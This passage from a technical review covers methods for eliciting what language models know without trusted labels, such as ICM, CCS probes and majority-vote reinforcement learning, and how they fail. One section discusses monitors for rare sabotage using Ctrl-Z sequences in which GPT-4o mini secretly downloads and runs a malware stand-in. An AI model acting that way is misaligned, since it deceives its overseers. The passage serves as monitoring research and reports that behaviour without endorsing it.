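In the weak-to-strong experiments, random errors did much less damage than a small model's errors. The difference may come from which model makes the errors. A small model's mistakes can teach the student errors it would not otherwise make. ICM's mistakes are ones the same model is already inclined to make, so they add little new error. They also fit together with the correct labels, whereas random flips make the concept harder to recognize. But because ICM's labels come from the model's own understanding of the concept, ICM has little ability to correct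 mistakes that follow from that understanding.

### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on training a chatbot, based on the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Hundreds of long conversations do not fit into one prompt, so they changed the procedure. The model first labeled all the examples directly. The researchers split the examples into several parts, finetuned a copy of the model on all parts but one, and had it relabel the remaining part. Where two labels contradicted each other, they kept the more confident one. They repeated this for every part and for several rounds. This is close to ordinary self-training, except that the first labels come from the pretrained model's own answers instead of a trusted set.

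They used this procedure to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant against each. A stronger production reward model scored the assistants' answers. The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, and it learned up to 2.5 times as fast. Because the scores came from a reward model, they do not directly measure how good the answers were.

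Tests of the reward models help explain the weakness in mathematics and code. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, human labels produced a more accurate reward model on average than unlabeled pairs did. The difference was clearest on two difficult test sets, one about chat and one about mathematics. Nearly all the reward models scored close to chance there, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels was 66 percent accurate. Those labels probably gave the model information it could not have derived from its own judgments. However, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6 percentage points with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15 with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

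An earlier version of the experiment gave a more favorable result with weaker models. Wen and colleagues had ICM label 6,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model was 75.0 percent accurate, against 72.2 percent for one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it won 60 percent of comparisons with the assistant trained using the human-label model. Both assistants did much worse than the publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training.

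### A preference the model cannot guess

ICM can only find a concept that the model would consider for the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They had a language model write pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

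The failure is expected, because the researchers designed this task to be impossible. A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the prompt or the poems connects that word with quality. A few trusted labels would supply the connection. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 unrelated rules besides the correct one, and each agrees with the person's choice on half of all pairs. After ten labeled pairs, only about one of the unrelated rules would still fit, and after fifteen there would probably be none. Seed labels have classically been used to pick out the correct rule in this way, and here the model's prior knowledge cannot replace them.

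Real tasks fall between this preference and mathematical correctness. For example, a company's definition of a harmful answer may mostly match ordinary usage, with a few exceptions. ICM would probably recover the ordinary part, but the exceptions would need a written description or labels.

### A cheaper way to get similar labels

ICM is slow because it rechecks all the existing labels whenever it considers a new one. Labeling $n$ examples takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs of the model, or half a million for 1,000 examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four powerful graphics processors, so they tested which parts of ICM are necessary.

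Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within 1 percentage point of its performance with correctly labeled examples. A random label carries no information about which responses are better, so the example must have helped by showing the model the form of the task. Across TruthfulQA, GSM8K verification and Alpaca, prompts with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between asking directly and using many true labels. Much of ICM's improvement on these tasks can therefore be achieved with just a few randomly labeled examples.

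*Iterated few-shot labeling* adds the model's own predictions:

1. Ask the model directly about a random subset of the examples.
2. Put eight of these examples into a prompt with the predicted labels, half of them "True" and half "False", and use such prompts to label a new subset.
3. Use the new labels as examples in longer prompts, with 32 or 128 examples, and label the data again.

This is self-training through the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. On GSM8K verification, random labels raised accuracy to at most about 61 percent, while true labels raised it to 68 percent. The model's own predictions took two rounds to make much progress toward 68 percent. Using only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after more rounds.

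The best version also enforces the logical rules after each round. For example, if several solutions to a problem give different answers, only the answer the model is most confident in can count as true. This version closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99 percent with finetuning. Labeling 1,000 examples with the longest prompts took about 40 minutes. Choosing each label in light of earlier ones probably increases mutual predictability, though the method never maximizes it directly.

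The near-parity with true labels disappeared when there was more training data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 on GSM8K verification and Alpaca, true labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods improved it less, usually not at all, or collapsed to 50 to 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during training, and labeling everything once in advance prevented it. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that 2,000 true labels mostly elicit what the model already knows, while 30,000 teach it something new. They did not test ICM on the larger sets.

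### What takes the place of trusted labels

All three methods do without labels for individual examples, but each needs other information to do the work of those labels.

| | CCS | ICM | Iterated few-shot labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the task | Pairs of opposite answers, and a salient difference between them in the activations | A written claim to judge, and the model's understanding of it | A written claim to judge, and the model's first answers |
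| Excluding trivial labelings | The confidence term and the subtraction of averages | Logical rules | Equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, with logical rules in the best version |
| Deciding which group is "true" | Nothing in the loss. The researchers used test labels | What the model learned about the word "true" in pretraining | What the model learned about the word "true" in pretraining |

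A person still has to write the prompt and the rules for ICM. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM still needs a human description of the task and gives people only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. They suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which responses follow them, and check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

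In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the missing supervision comes from the model's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to answers because of its pretraining. They consider the whole process semi-supervised, even though the search for labels uses no supervision, because pretraining has already supplied the signal. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. To compute it, the model predicts the first answer without seeing the others, the second given the first, and so on. ICM's score is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others.

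The difference matters when wrong answers support each other. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of two related claims, and a probability of 0.9 to the second if the first is true. The probability that both are true is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the probability that both are false is 0.89, so "both false" scores about 10 times higher on coherence. ICM instead multiplies the probability of each label given the other, which gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for "both true" and about 0.98 for "both false", a factor of only 1.2. Each label makes the other look likely, so the score barely reflects how improbable the pair was to begin with.

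Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for learners that also have $N$ trusted labels. The learner chooses the labeling with the highest accuracy on these labels minus a penalty,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $L = -\log_2 \mathcal{P}(\pi)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the labeling $\pi$ under the prior $\mathcal{P}$, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. A labeling that the model finds more probable has a smaller penalty. Among all priors, the one closest to the process that generates the true answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy in the worst case. A pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice, they argue, because it has learned from the most data.

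The guarantee is too loose to account for the experimental results. If a model gives each answer in a set of 1,000 a probability of 90 percent, describing the set takes 152 bits. With 1,000 trusted labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 39 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 62,000 labels. With no trusted labels, the formula gives no guarantee, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the search will still work. Their theory does show that the search depends on how well the prior matches the truth. If people consistently believe something false and write about it often, the false belief may be probable and coherent under the model's prior.

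## Tests in which the wanted concept is not the most salient one

On the standard tests of unsupervised elicitation, truth may well be the most salient difference between the examples. In real use, other differences may stand out more, such as whether a statement sounds liberal or whether an expert agrees with it. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which a concept other than the target is also highly salient.

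### Any labeling can satisfy the consistency loss

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question probabilities that add up to 1, with one close to 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this objective does not favor truth over any other way of answering the questions.

Their first theorem applies to any rule $h$ that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question $q$, for example by whether the question mentions an animal. If a probe has $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe has zero loss while answering every question according to $h$.

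The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain, as trained probes are. Pick any questions on which you would like the opposite answer, and replace $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. The consistency term stays the same, because

$$\big[(1-p^+) - p^-\big]^2 = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 .$$

Reversing a probe's answer, by replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$, can change the confidence term, $\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$, but only because the original loss measures closeness to 0 and not to 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and reversing the answer only reorders these four numbers. For example, a probe that gives the two versions 90 and 20 percent and one that gives them 10 and 80 percent both have a corrected loss of 0.02, although they answer the question in opposite ways. Reversing the right set of answers can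 therefore make any probe produce any desired labeling at the same corrected loss.

The theorems mean that the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth in particular. They do not show that training would find a wrong labeling, or that a linear probe can express every labeling. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, so it could not reproduce labels chosen by coin flips on an unlimited number of questions.

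### A character's opinion instead of the right answer

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In a modified version of the test, they described a character called Alice in the prompt as an expert with whom everyone agrees. After each review, they added a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random.

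The probes classified the reviews well without Alice, but with Alice they accurately predicted her opinion and not the review's sentiment. The same happened with two simpler methods that don't use the consistency loss. One splits the examples along the direction in which their activations vary most, and the other sorts them into two clusters. A probe trained on true labels still worked well, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

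Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word after "I think it is". This explanation is simpler than concluding that the probes had found the beliefs of a simulated person.

A subtler test gives some evidence that CCS probes can do more than match words. The prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong topic for these texts, while the two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. In a post about the study, Farquhar and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to show that CCS would discover the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. They wrote statements associated with the stance and those beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent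 and inaccurate probes.

They nevertheless think there is a more than 95 percent chance that CCS will not directly help with alignment, and about a 70 percent chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general will not. A capable language model has to represent what many different people and groups believe in order to predict their writing. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency rules may not distinguish the model's own knowledge from those beliefs.

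### Subtracting the distraction

CCS compares two versions of each question to cancel out anything they share. Alice's opinion is the same in both versions, so a probe that detected only her opinion would give both the same probability and have a high loss. Farquhar and colleagues explain in the comments on their post that this protection fails because the model seems to have a separate direction for whether the proposed answer matches Alice's opinion. Like correctness, this match is true of one version and false of the other. Subtracting the average activations of all the "positive" versions and all the "negative" versions does not remove it.

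This also explains why many probes sorted the reviews by the last word of the prompt when half of the prompts ended with "banana" and half with "shed". Here the combined feature is "positive with banana, or negative with shed", which seems useless to a language model. But Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to disprove that models represent such combinations and found that they do.

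Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) base a remedy on this explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They first average the activations of the two versions of each question, which should cancel out the two answers and leave what the versions share, such as "banana". They then cluster these averages and do the subtraction separately within each cluster. Among the prompts that end in "banana", "positive with banana" is the same as "positive", so the subtraction removes it.

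The table shows the percentage of film reviews that each method classified correctly using Mistral-7B. In each test, the second method splits the examples along the direction in which they vary most.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary subtraction | Cluster-Norm | Probe with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Greatest variation | 51 | 81 | 94 |
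| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Greatest variation | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found the problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, but most classified the reviews little better than chance. In a topic-classification test, they could not reproduce the original failure on any of three models, and CCS was accurate with either type of subtraction.

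Cluster-Norm can only remove a distraction that forms visible clusters. It also needs both true and false answers in each cluster, because subtracting the average of a cluster in which every "Yes" is true would remove the information about truth as well. It does not help when the prompt changes how knowledgeable the model's answers are. On a dataset of common misconceptions, attributing the answers to a careful professor raised the accuracy of CCS from 66 to 76 percent, and adding Cluster-Norm left both figures almost unchanged.

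### A broader set of tests

Real datasets rarely have a word like "banana" at the end of half their examples, so Canavan and colleagues built tests around three more realistic problems: competing features, unequal classes and questions with no correct answer. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Dataset | Question for the model | What makes it difficult |
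|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with added features | Which of two solutions to a mathematical problem is correct? | One solution, chosen at random, has a professor's support, odd punctuation or a changed tense |
| LIAR | Is a political statement factually correct? | Political leaning is unrelated to correctness |
| Civil Comments | Is an online comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity competes with explicitness |
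| GSM8K with unequal classes | Is a solution correct? | Between 0 and 100 percent of training solutions are correct |
| Ctrl-Z | Is a sequence of ten computer commands suspicious? | 50, 99 or 100 percent of training sequences are safe |
| GSM8K with political opinions | Is a claim correct? | The political claims have no correct answer |

They compared four kinds of method, besides the hybrids and ensembles they proposed as remedies:

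- **Prompting without true labels.** The model answers directly, after seeing randomly labeled examples, or after several rounds of the iterated few-shot labeling that Shrivastava and colleagues developed.
- **Probes without labels.** These were CCS, the direction of greatest variation, and a random direction for comparison.
- **A probe trained on easy labels.** It learned from true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then had to judge the harder task.
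- **Ceilings.** A prompt with correctly labeled examples and a probe trained on true labels from the task itself indicate what the model could do with full supervision.

The probes had some help that a real user would lack. For example, the researchers read the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems, and finding that layer requires true labels.

### Following the more salient feature

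On GSM8K, the strongest distraction was adding "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" to the prompt, followed by the result of one of the two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time, so a drop of 10 points means it followed the professor on only some of the problems. For example, a method that is normally 80 percent accurate would fall to 70 percent if it followed the professor on a third of the problems.

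Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. But they inferred its salience from the damage, so the explanation is partly circular. Laurito and colleagues define salience as the amount of variation a feature causes in the activations, which one could measure beforehand. Unlike punctuation, the professor's opinion is also normally good evidence. A model that has learned from human writing that professors are usually right about arithmetic has a reason to give it weight. This makes the opinion a good stand-in for human error, because confident experts will often be wrong about tasks that are too hard for people.

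LIAR resembles the four-cluster example, with true and false statements on both sides of politics. The prompt asked either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. When it asked about politics, every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness. This was still true when it asked about correctness, except for one type of ensemble. The reason may be partly that a statement's wording often reveals its politics, while checking it requires facts that a small model may not have.

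Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the results on Civil Comments, where both toxicity and sexual explicitness are usually visible in the text. The prompt named sexual explicitness in plain words, but the labels from every method except iterated few-shot labeling matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. In the poem experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the model had no way of knowing that the researchers preferred poems about the sun.

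The easy-label probe made the same mistake, though it had learned from correct labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a general reason why correct labels may not be enough. Suppose a model has to tell an ally the truth about a secret and tell a rival the opposite. If all the training examples involve allies, "the true answer" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" have identical labels, so the labels don't determine which concept the probe learns. Labeled examples with rivals would separate the two concepts, because they give opposite answers there. Comparisons of numbers likewise cannot separate truth from what people believe.

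Easy labels did better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), where probes trained on easier problems found the correct answers to harder ones. But finetuning had put knowledge of the true answers into the models, which may have made truth easier to find than usual.

### Training sets with few or no failures

Someone who searches an AI system's actions for rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the study, that this imbalance should be a problem for CCS because of how it subtracts averages.

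A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that along one direction in the activations, the true version of a claim has the value 1 and the false version −1, and that a share $\pi$ of the claims is correct. The "Yes" versions then average $2\pi - 1$ and the "No" versions $1 - 2\pi$. After these averages have been subtracted, the difference between the two versions is

$$4(1-\pi) \text{ for a correct claim}, \qquad -4\pi \text{ for an incorrect one},$$

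and its variance is $16\,\pi(1-\pi)$. That is 4 when half the claims are correct, 0.16 when 99 percent are, and 0 when all of them are. At 99 percent, truth causes only a 25th of the variation it causes in a balanced set, so another feature can easily overtake it.

The results on GSM8K fit this model only partly. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and the direction of greatest variation did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both did at least as well as with a balanced set, although the formula predicts the same result in both cases. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation related to truth, while the language model represents correct solutions more similarly. This does little to help a supervisor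 looking for rare failures, since most of the available examples will be correct.

Ctrl-Z is closer to that situation. Its sequences come from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini did a computing task, either honestly or while secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Random guessing would do this half the time.

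With 99 or 100 percent safe examples in training, only the easy-label probe ranked more than 75 percent of such pairs correctly, reaching 87 percent with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe had learned only from comparisons of numbers. It did not use the unlabeled sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. With the smaller model, it reached only 67 percent, while CCS could reach 75 percent with a balanced training set. According to the blog post, unsupervised methods already did poorly on the balanced set because of other salient features, such as the length of the answers.

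The dataset also contains a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would rank $0.58 + 0.5 \times 0.42 = 79$ percent of pairs correctly. A method could therefore score fairly well on this test without finding the target concept. The easy-label probe is less likely to have relied on this shortcut, because it never trained on the sequences.

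Canavan and colleagues mention, but do not test, rebalancing the training set by asking the model directly which sequences look suspicious. This would help little if failures are very rare. Suppose 1 percent of sequences are malicious and the model's first guess is right 80 percent of the time for both malicious and benign sequences. Fewer than 4 percent of the sequences it flags would be malicious, so a new training set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sequences would still be only about 2 percent malicious.

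### Questions without a correct answer

Many real questions have no objective answer, or none that the model could know, and a good method should be uncertain about them. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political opinions something in between.

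They measured *relative confidence*, the share of the overall variation in scores that comes from differences among the mathematical solutions. Let $G$ be the scores on mathematics, with mean $\mu_G$, and $P$ the scores on politics, with mean $\mu_P$. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

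Suppose half the mathematical solutions score 1 and half score −1. Relative confidence is 100 percent if every political opinion scores 0, 80 percent if half the opinions score 0.5 and half score −0.5, and 50 percent if half score 1 and half score −1. It falls toward 0 if a method instead gives all the solutions one score and all the opinions another.

Several methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time, but none that lacked labels from the task reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. If the average scores for the two subjects are equal, a relative confidence of 60 percent means the political scores are still about 82 percent as spread out as the mathematical ones.

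CCS and iterated few-shot labeling failed in different ways. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics, the most obvious difference in the data. Iterated few-shot labeling judged the mathematics well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its users would see confident, consistent labels on political questions that have no correct answer. The probe trained on true labels, with a target of 50 percent for political opinions, did well on both measures, so the model's activations contain the wanted distinction.

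This failure is built into many of the methods. CCS penalizes a probe for assigning 50 percent to both versions of a question, and iterated few-shot labeling must label every example true or false. Rewarding confidence is reasonable in classical semi-supervised learning, where every image belongs to one of the known classes. The test is rather artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, because mathematics and political opinion are so easy to tell apart. Questions that are merely too hard for the model might look much more like those it can answer.

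### Ensembles and easy labels as remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the methods in two ways. The first was an ensemble, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that truth is among the features they find, even if it is not the most salient. The probes were either random or the directions in which the activations varied most. In the simplest version, each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This keeps probes from canceling each other out, but it gives truth no advantage over any other feature that many probes share.

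The second remedy was to add trusted labels on easy examples, in one of two ways. One method trains a single probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the ordinary supervised loss on comparisons of numbers and the CCS loss on the unlabeled hard examples. This is the classical semi-supervised recipe, except that the labeled examples are easier than the unlabeled ones. The other method uses the easy labels to weight an ensemble. If $A_i$ is the share of easy true–false pairs that probe $i$ ranks correctly, its weight is proportional to

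$$e^{(A_i - 0.5)/0.1}.$$

A probe that ranks 90 percent of the pairs correctly gets 55 times the weight of one that ranks them at random. But in an ensemble of 256 probes where all the others rank at random, the accurate probe would have only 18 percent of the total weight.

The remedies helped on only some tests. On LIAR, when the prompt asked for factual correctness, only ensembles built from the directions of greatest variation produced labels that matched correctness better than political leaning. The same ensembles did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. Rescaling all the probes so that their scores varied equally, which was meant to keep the most salient directions from dominating, made ensembles worse on GSM8K with the professor's opinion. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve results there either. The professor names a different number in every problem, so the prompts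 may not form clusters as clear as those for "banana" and "shed".

On Ctrl-Z with 99 or 100 percent safe examples, the easy-label probe alone scored 87 percent, while no other method, including the hybrids, exceeded 75 percent. Mey and Loog warn about this kind of harm from unlabeled data, and a supervisor whose only trusted labels are for number comparisons could not have detected it.

Easy labels should be able to exclude a feature that has nothing to do with the easy task. Political leaning does not help decide which of two numbers is larger, so a probe that detects it should get little weight. But a probe that detects what people believe would get as much weight as one that detects truth.

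Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that finetune the model or use a weak-to-strong confidence loss. They note that such confidence losses resemble the unsupervised losses they tested, so similar failures seem likely, but the experiments do not establish this. Liu and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training with spurious correlations, but in image classifiers, where the teacher's labels still carried information about the right classes.

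Finetuning could matter because it can change which concepts are salient. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, one statement of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the probes on Chinchilla and the original T5. A version of T5 finetuned to follow instructions was harder to distract, and the researchers used five statements to get a similarly clear effect. But this kind of finetuning relies on examples of good answers, so if it makes truth more salient, that is partly because people supplied those examples.

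## Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answers

Language models can also train on their own answers through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. When nobody knows the correct answer, developers can use the model's most frequent answer instead. For a while, this often improves the model about as much as using correct answers would, but with longer training its accuracy can fall almost to zero.

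### Turning a vote into a reward

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a number of responses to the same question, typically between 8 and 64. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer, and they differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the others.
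4. Adjust the model's weights to make responses with an above-average reward more likely.
5. Repeat with further questions, sampling each time from the updated model.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own majority answers is a form of pseudo-labeling. It uses the model's most common answer as the label, whereas Lee's method used the most probable class. Training also strengthens the reasoning that led to the majority answer.

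Majority-vote training is prone to confirmation bias, in which a model reinforces its own mistakes. Arazo and colleagues described this problem for image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020). One of their remedies was to include a minimum number of correctly labeled images in every training batch, but majority-vote training can't do this because it has no labels known to be correct.

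A vote is more reliable than a single response only if the model's most likely answer is correct. If a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60 percent of the time, a vote of 11 responses is right 75 percent of the time and a vote of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same votes are right 25 and 2 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance in sampling from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce the first kind of error, but they also make a wrong answer more certain to win if it is the most likely one. Without outside information, a supervisor generally cannot detect the second kind, because a clear majority looks equally reliable whether it is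 right or wrong.

### A wrong answer that starts at 40 percent

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the correct answer 35 percent of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25 percent. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If the winner's share is $p$ before an update, its share afterward is

$$p' = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + 1 - p},$$

where $a > 1$ measures how strongly the update favors rewarded responses. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this formula for a model trained as far as possible on the result of one vote. A single real update goes only part of the way, which corresponds to a smaller $a$. The table uses $a = 1.5$ and assumes that the other answers shrink in proportion.

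| Updates | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 29.2% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The calculation would be the same if the answer with 40 percent were correct. A five-percentage-point lead therefore decides whether the model ends up almost always right or almost always wrong on this question. The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training can similarly keep a prediction on the side of the threshold where the prediction started.

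He et al. call this process *sharpening*. They prove that if the same answer stays the most common and its share rises with every update, the model eventually gives only that answer. The responses that reach this answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so training selects from reasoning the model could already produce.

Other rewards measure the model's certainty directly instead of taking a vote, for example by the average entropy of its next-word predictions. They apply the idea behind Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy penalty to whole responses. He et al. show that these rewards also sharpen the initial distribution, but can fail in additional ways. In their experiments, rewarding a response's probability made responses too short, because each added word lowers that probability. If every word has a probability of 99 percent, a response of 100 words has a probability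 of 37 percent and one of 500 words only 0.7 percent. Rewarding low average entropy made responses repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting degraded more slowly, as did *self-certainty*, a reward for next-word predictions that are far from uniform.

### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematical problems. On three sets of competition problems, training on the model's own majority answers at first did at least as well as training on true answers. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried five rewards and varied four training settings, including the number of responses per question, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, the collapse came after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

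They argue that the timing depends mainly on the model's *prior*, meaning how well its initial confidence in an answer tracks whether the answer is correct. For example, the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no accurate rewards left by step 200. A related model of the same size, already finetuned on worked solutions from a stronger model, kept more than 80 percent of its rewards accurate throughout. Because those solutions came from outside the model, the more stable run was not free of supervision.

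He and colleagues propose using the collapse to measure a model's prior. They record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers. They present this as a measure that needs no labels, but reward accuracy compares the vote-based rewards with rewards based on true answers, so a supervisor without true answers would need another sign of collapse.

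To study sharpening more closely, they also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using an entropy-based reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

For six problems, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, but training on any one of them corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This is a small test, and those two were the problems that the model also learned to solve when it trained on them directly. Still, it shows that a wrong reward on one question can improve the answer to another, an effect that the formula for a single question leaves out.

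### One answer to every question

Effects can also spread harmfully between questions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained the same Qwen model by majority vote on 7,500 mathematical problems. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. By the end, it answered "1" to nearly every question. The correct answer was 1 for about 2.4 percent of them, which accounts for all its remaining accuracy.

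In one response, the model correctly derived that two numbers add up to −5/3, then gave 1 as its final answer. It had learned to match the majority answer without using its own reasoning.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how a network chooses its final answer. Each possible answer $k$ gets a score

$$\ell_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k,$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of question $x$. The term $b_k$ is the same for every question. If "1" wins slightly more votes than other answers, training raises $b_1$, which makes "1" more likely everywhere and helps it win more votes. Once all the responses to a question agree, none has an above-average reward, so there is no update that could undo the collapse.

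Their remedy was to leave the final answer out of the update. The vote still determined the reward, but training strengthened only the reasoning before the answer. They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the vote, and improved the estimate of that share by having the model compare pairs of its responses. With the small Qwen model, the average score on nine benchmarks was 32.6 percent with majority voting, 35.2 percent with their method and 35.6 percent with true answers. For methods that collapsed, they reported the best model from before the collapse. They chose that model using labeled problems, so a supervisor without labels would not know when to stop training.

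Training stayed stable when the final answer's contribution to the update had a quarter of its usual weight, slowly got worse at a half and quickly collapsed at three quarters. A larger model with 14 billion parameters did not collapse under ordinary majority voting, but it ended slightly worse than it started, with accuracy rising from 76.3 to 79.8 percent and then falling to 75.1. The paper's method finished at 80.3 percent.

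The spread of a single answer is also a warning sign that needs no labels. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers in each batch and found that the number dropped sharply as accuracy collapsed. If a batch of unrelated questions produces only a few different answers, something has almost certainly gone wrong. This sign would be less useful for yes/no questions, which have only two possible answers.

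### Small sets of questions

Training on fewer problems can prevent a collapse. He and colleagues trained on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 and 128 but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They suggest that the model memorizes answers to a small set without changing much elsewhere. With 32 problems, its predictions moved only about half as far from the original model as with 512. Training on 32 problems may also have stayed stable because the model's answers to each problem soon all agreed, and under the usual update rule, training has little further effect once that happens.

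Training on a small set of problems remained stable even when the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was incorrect and had more than 40 percent of the votes. Training on these problems made the model certain of the wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other sets of problems improved.

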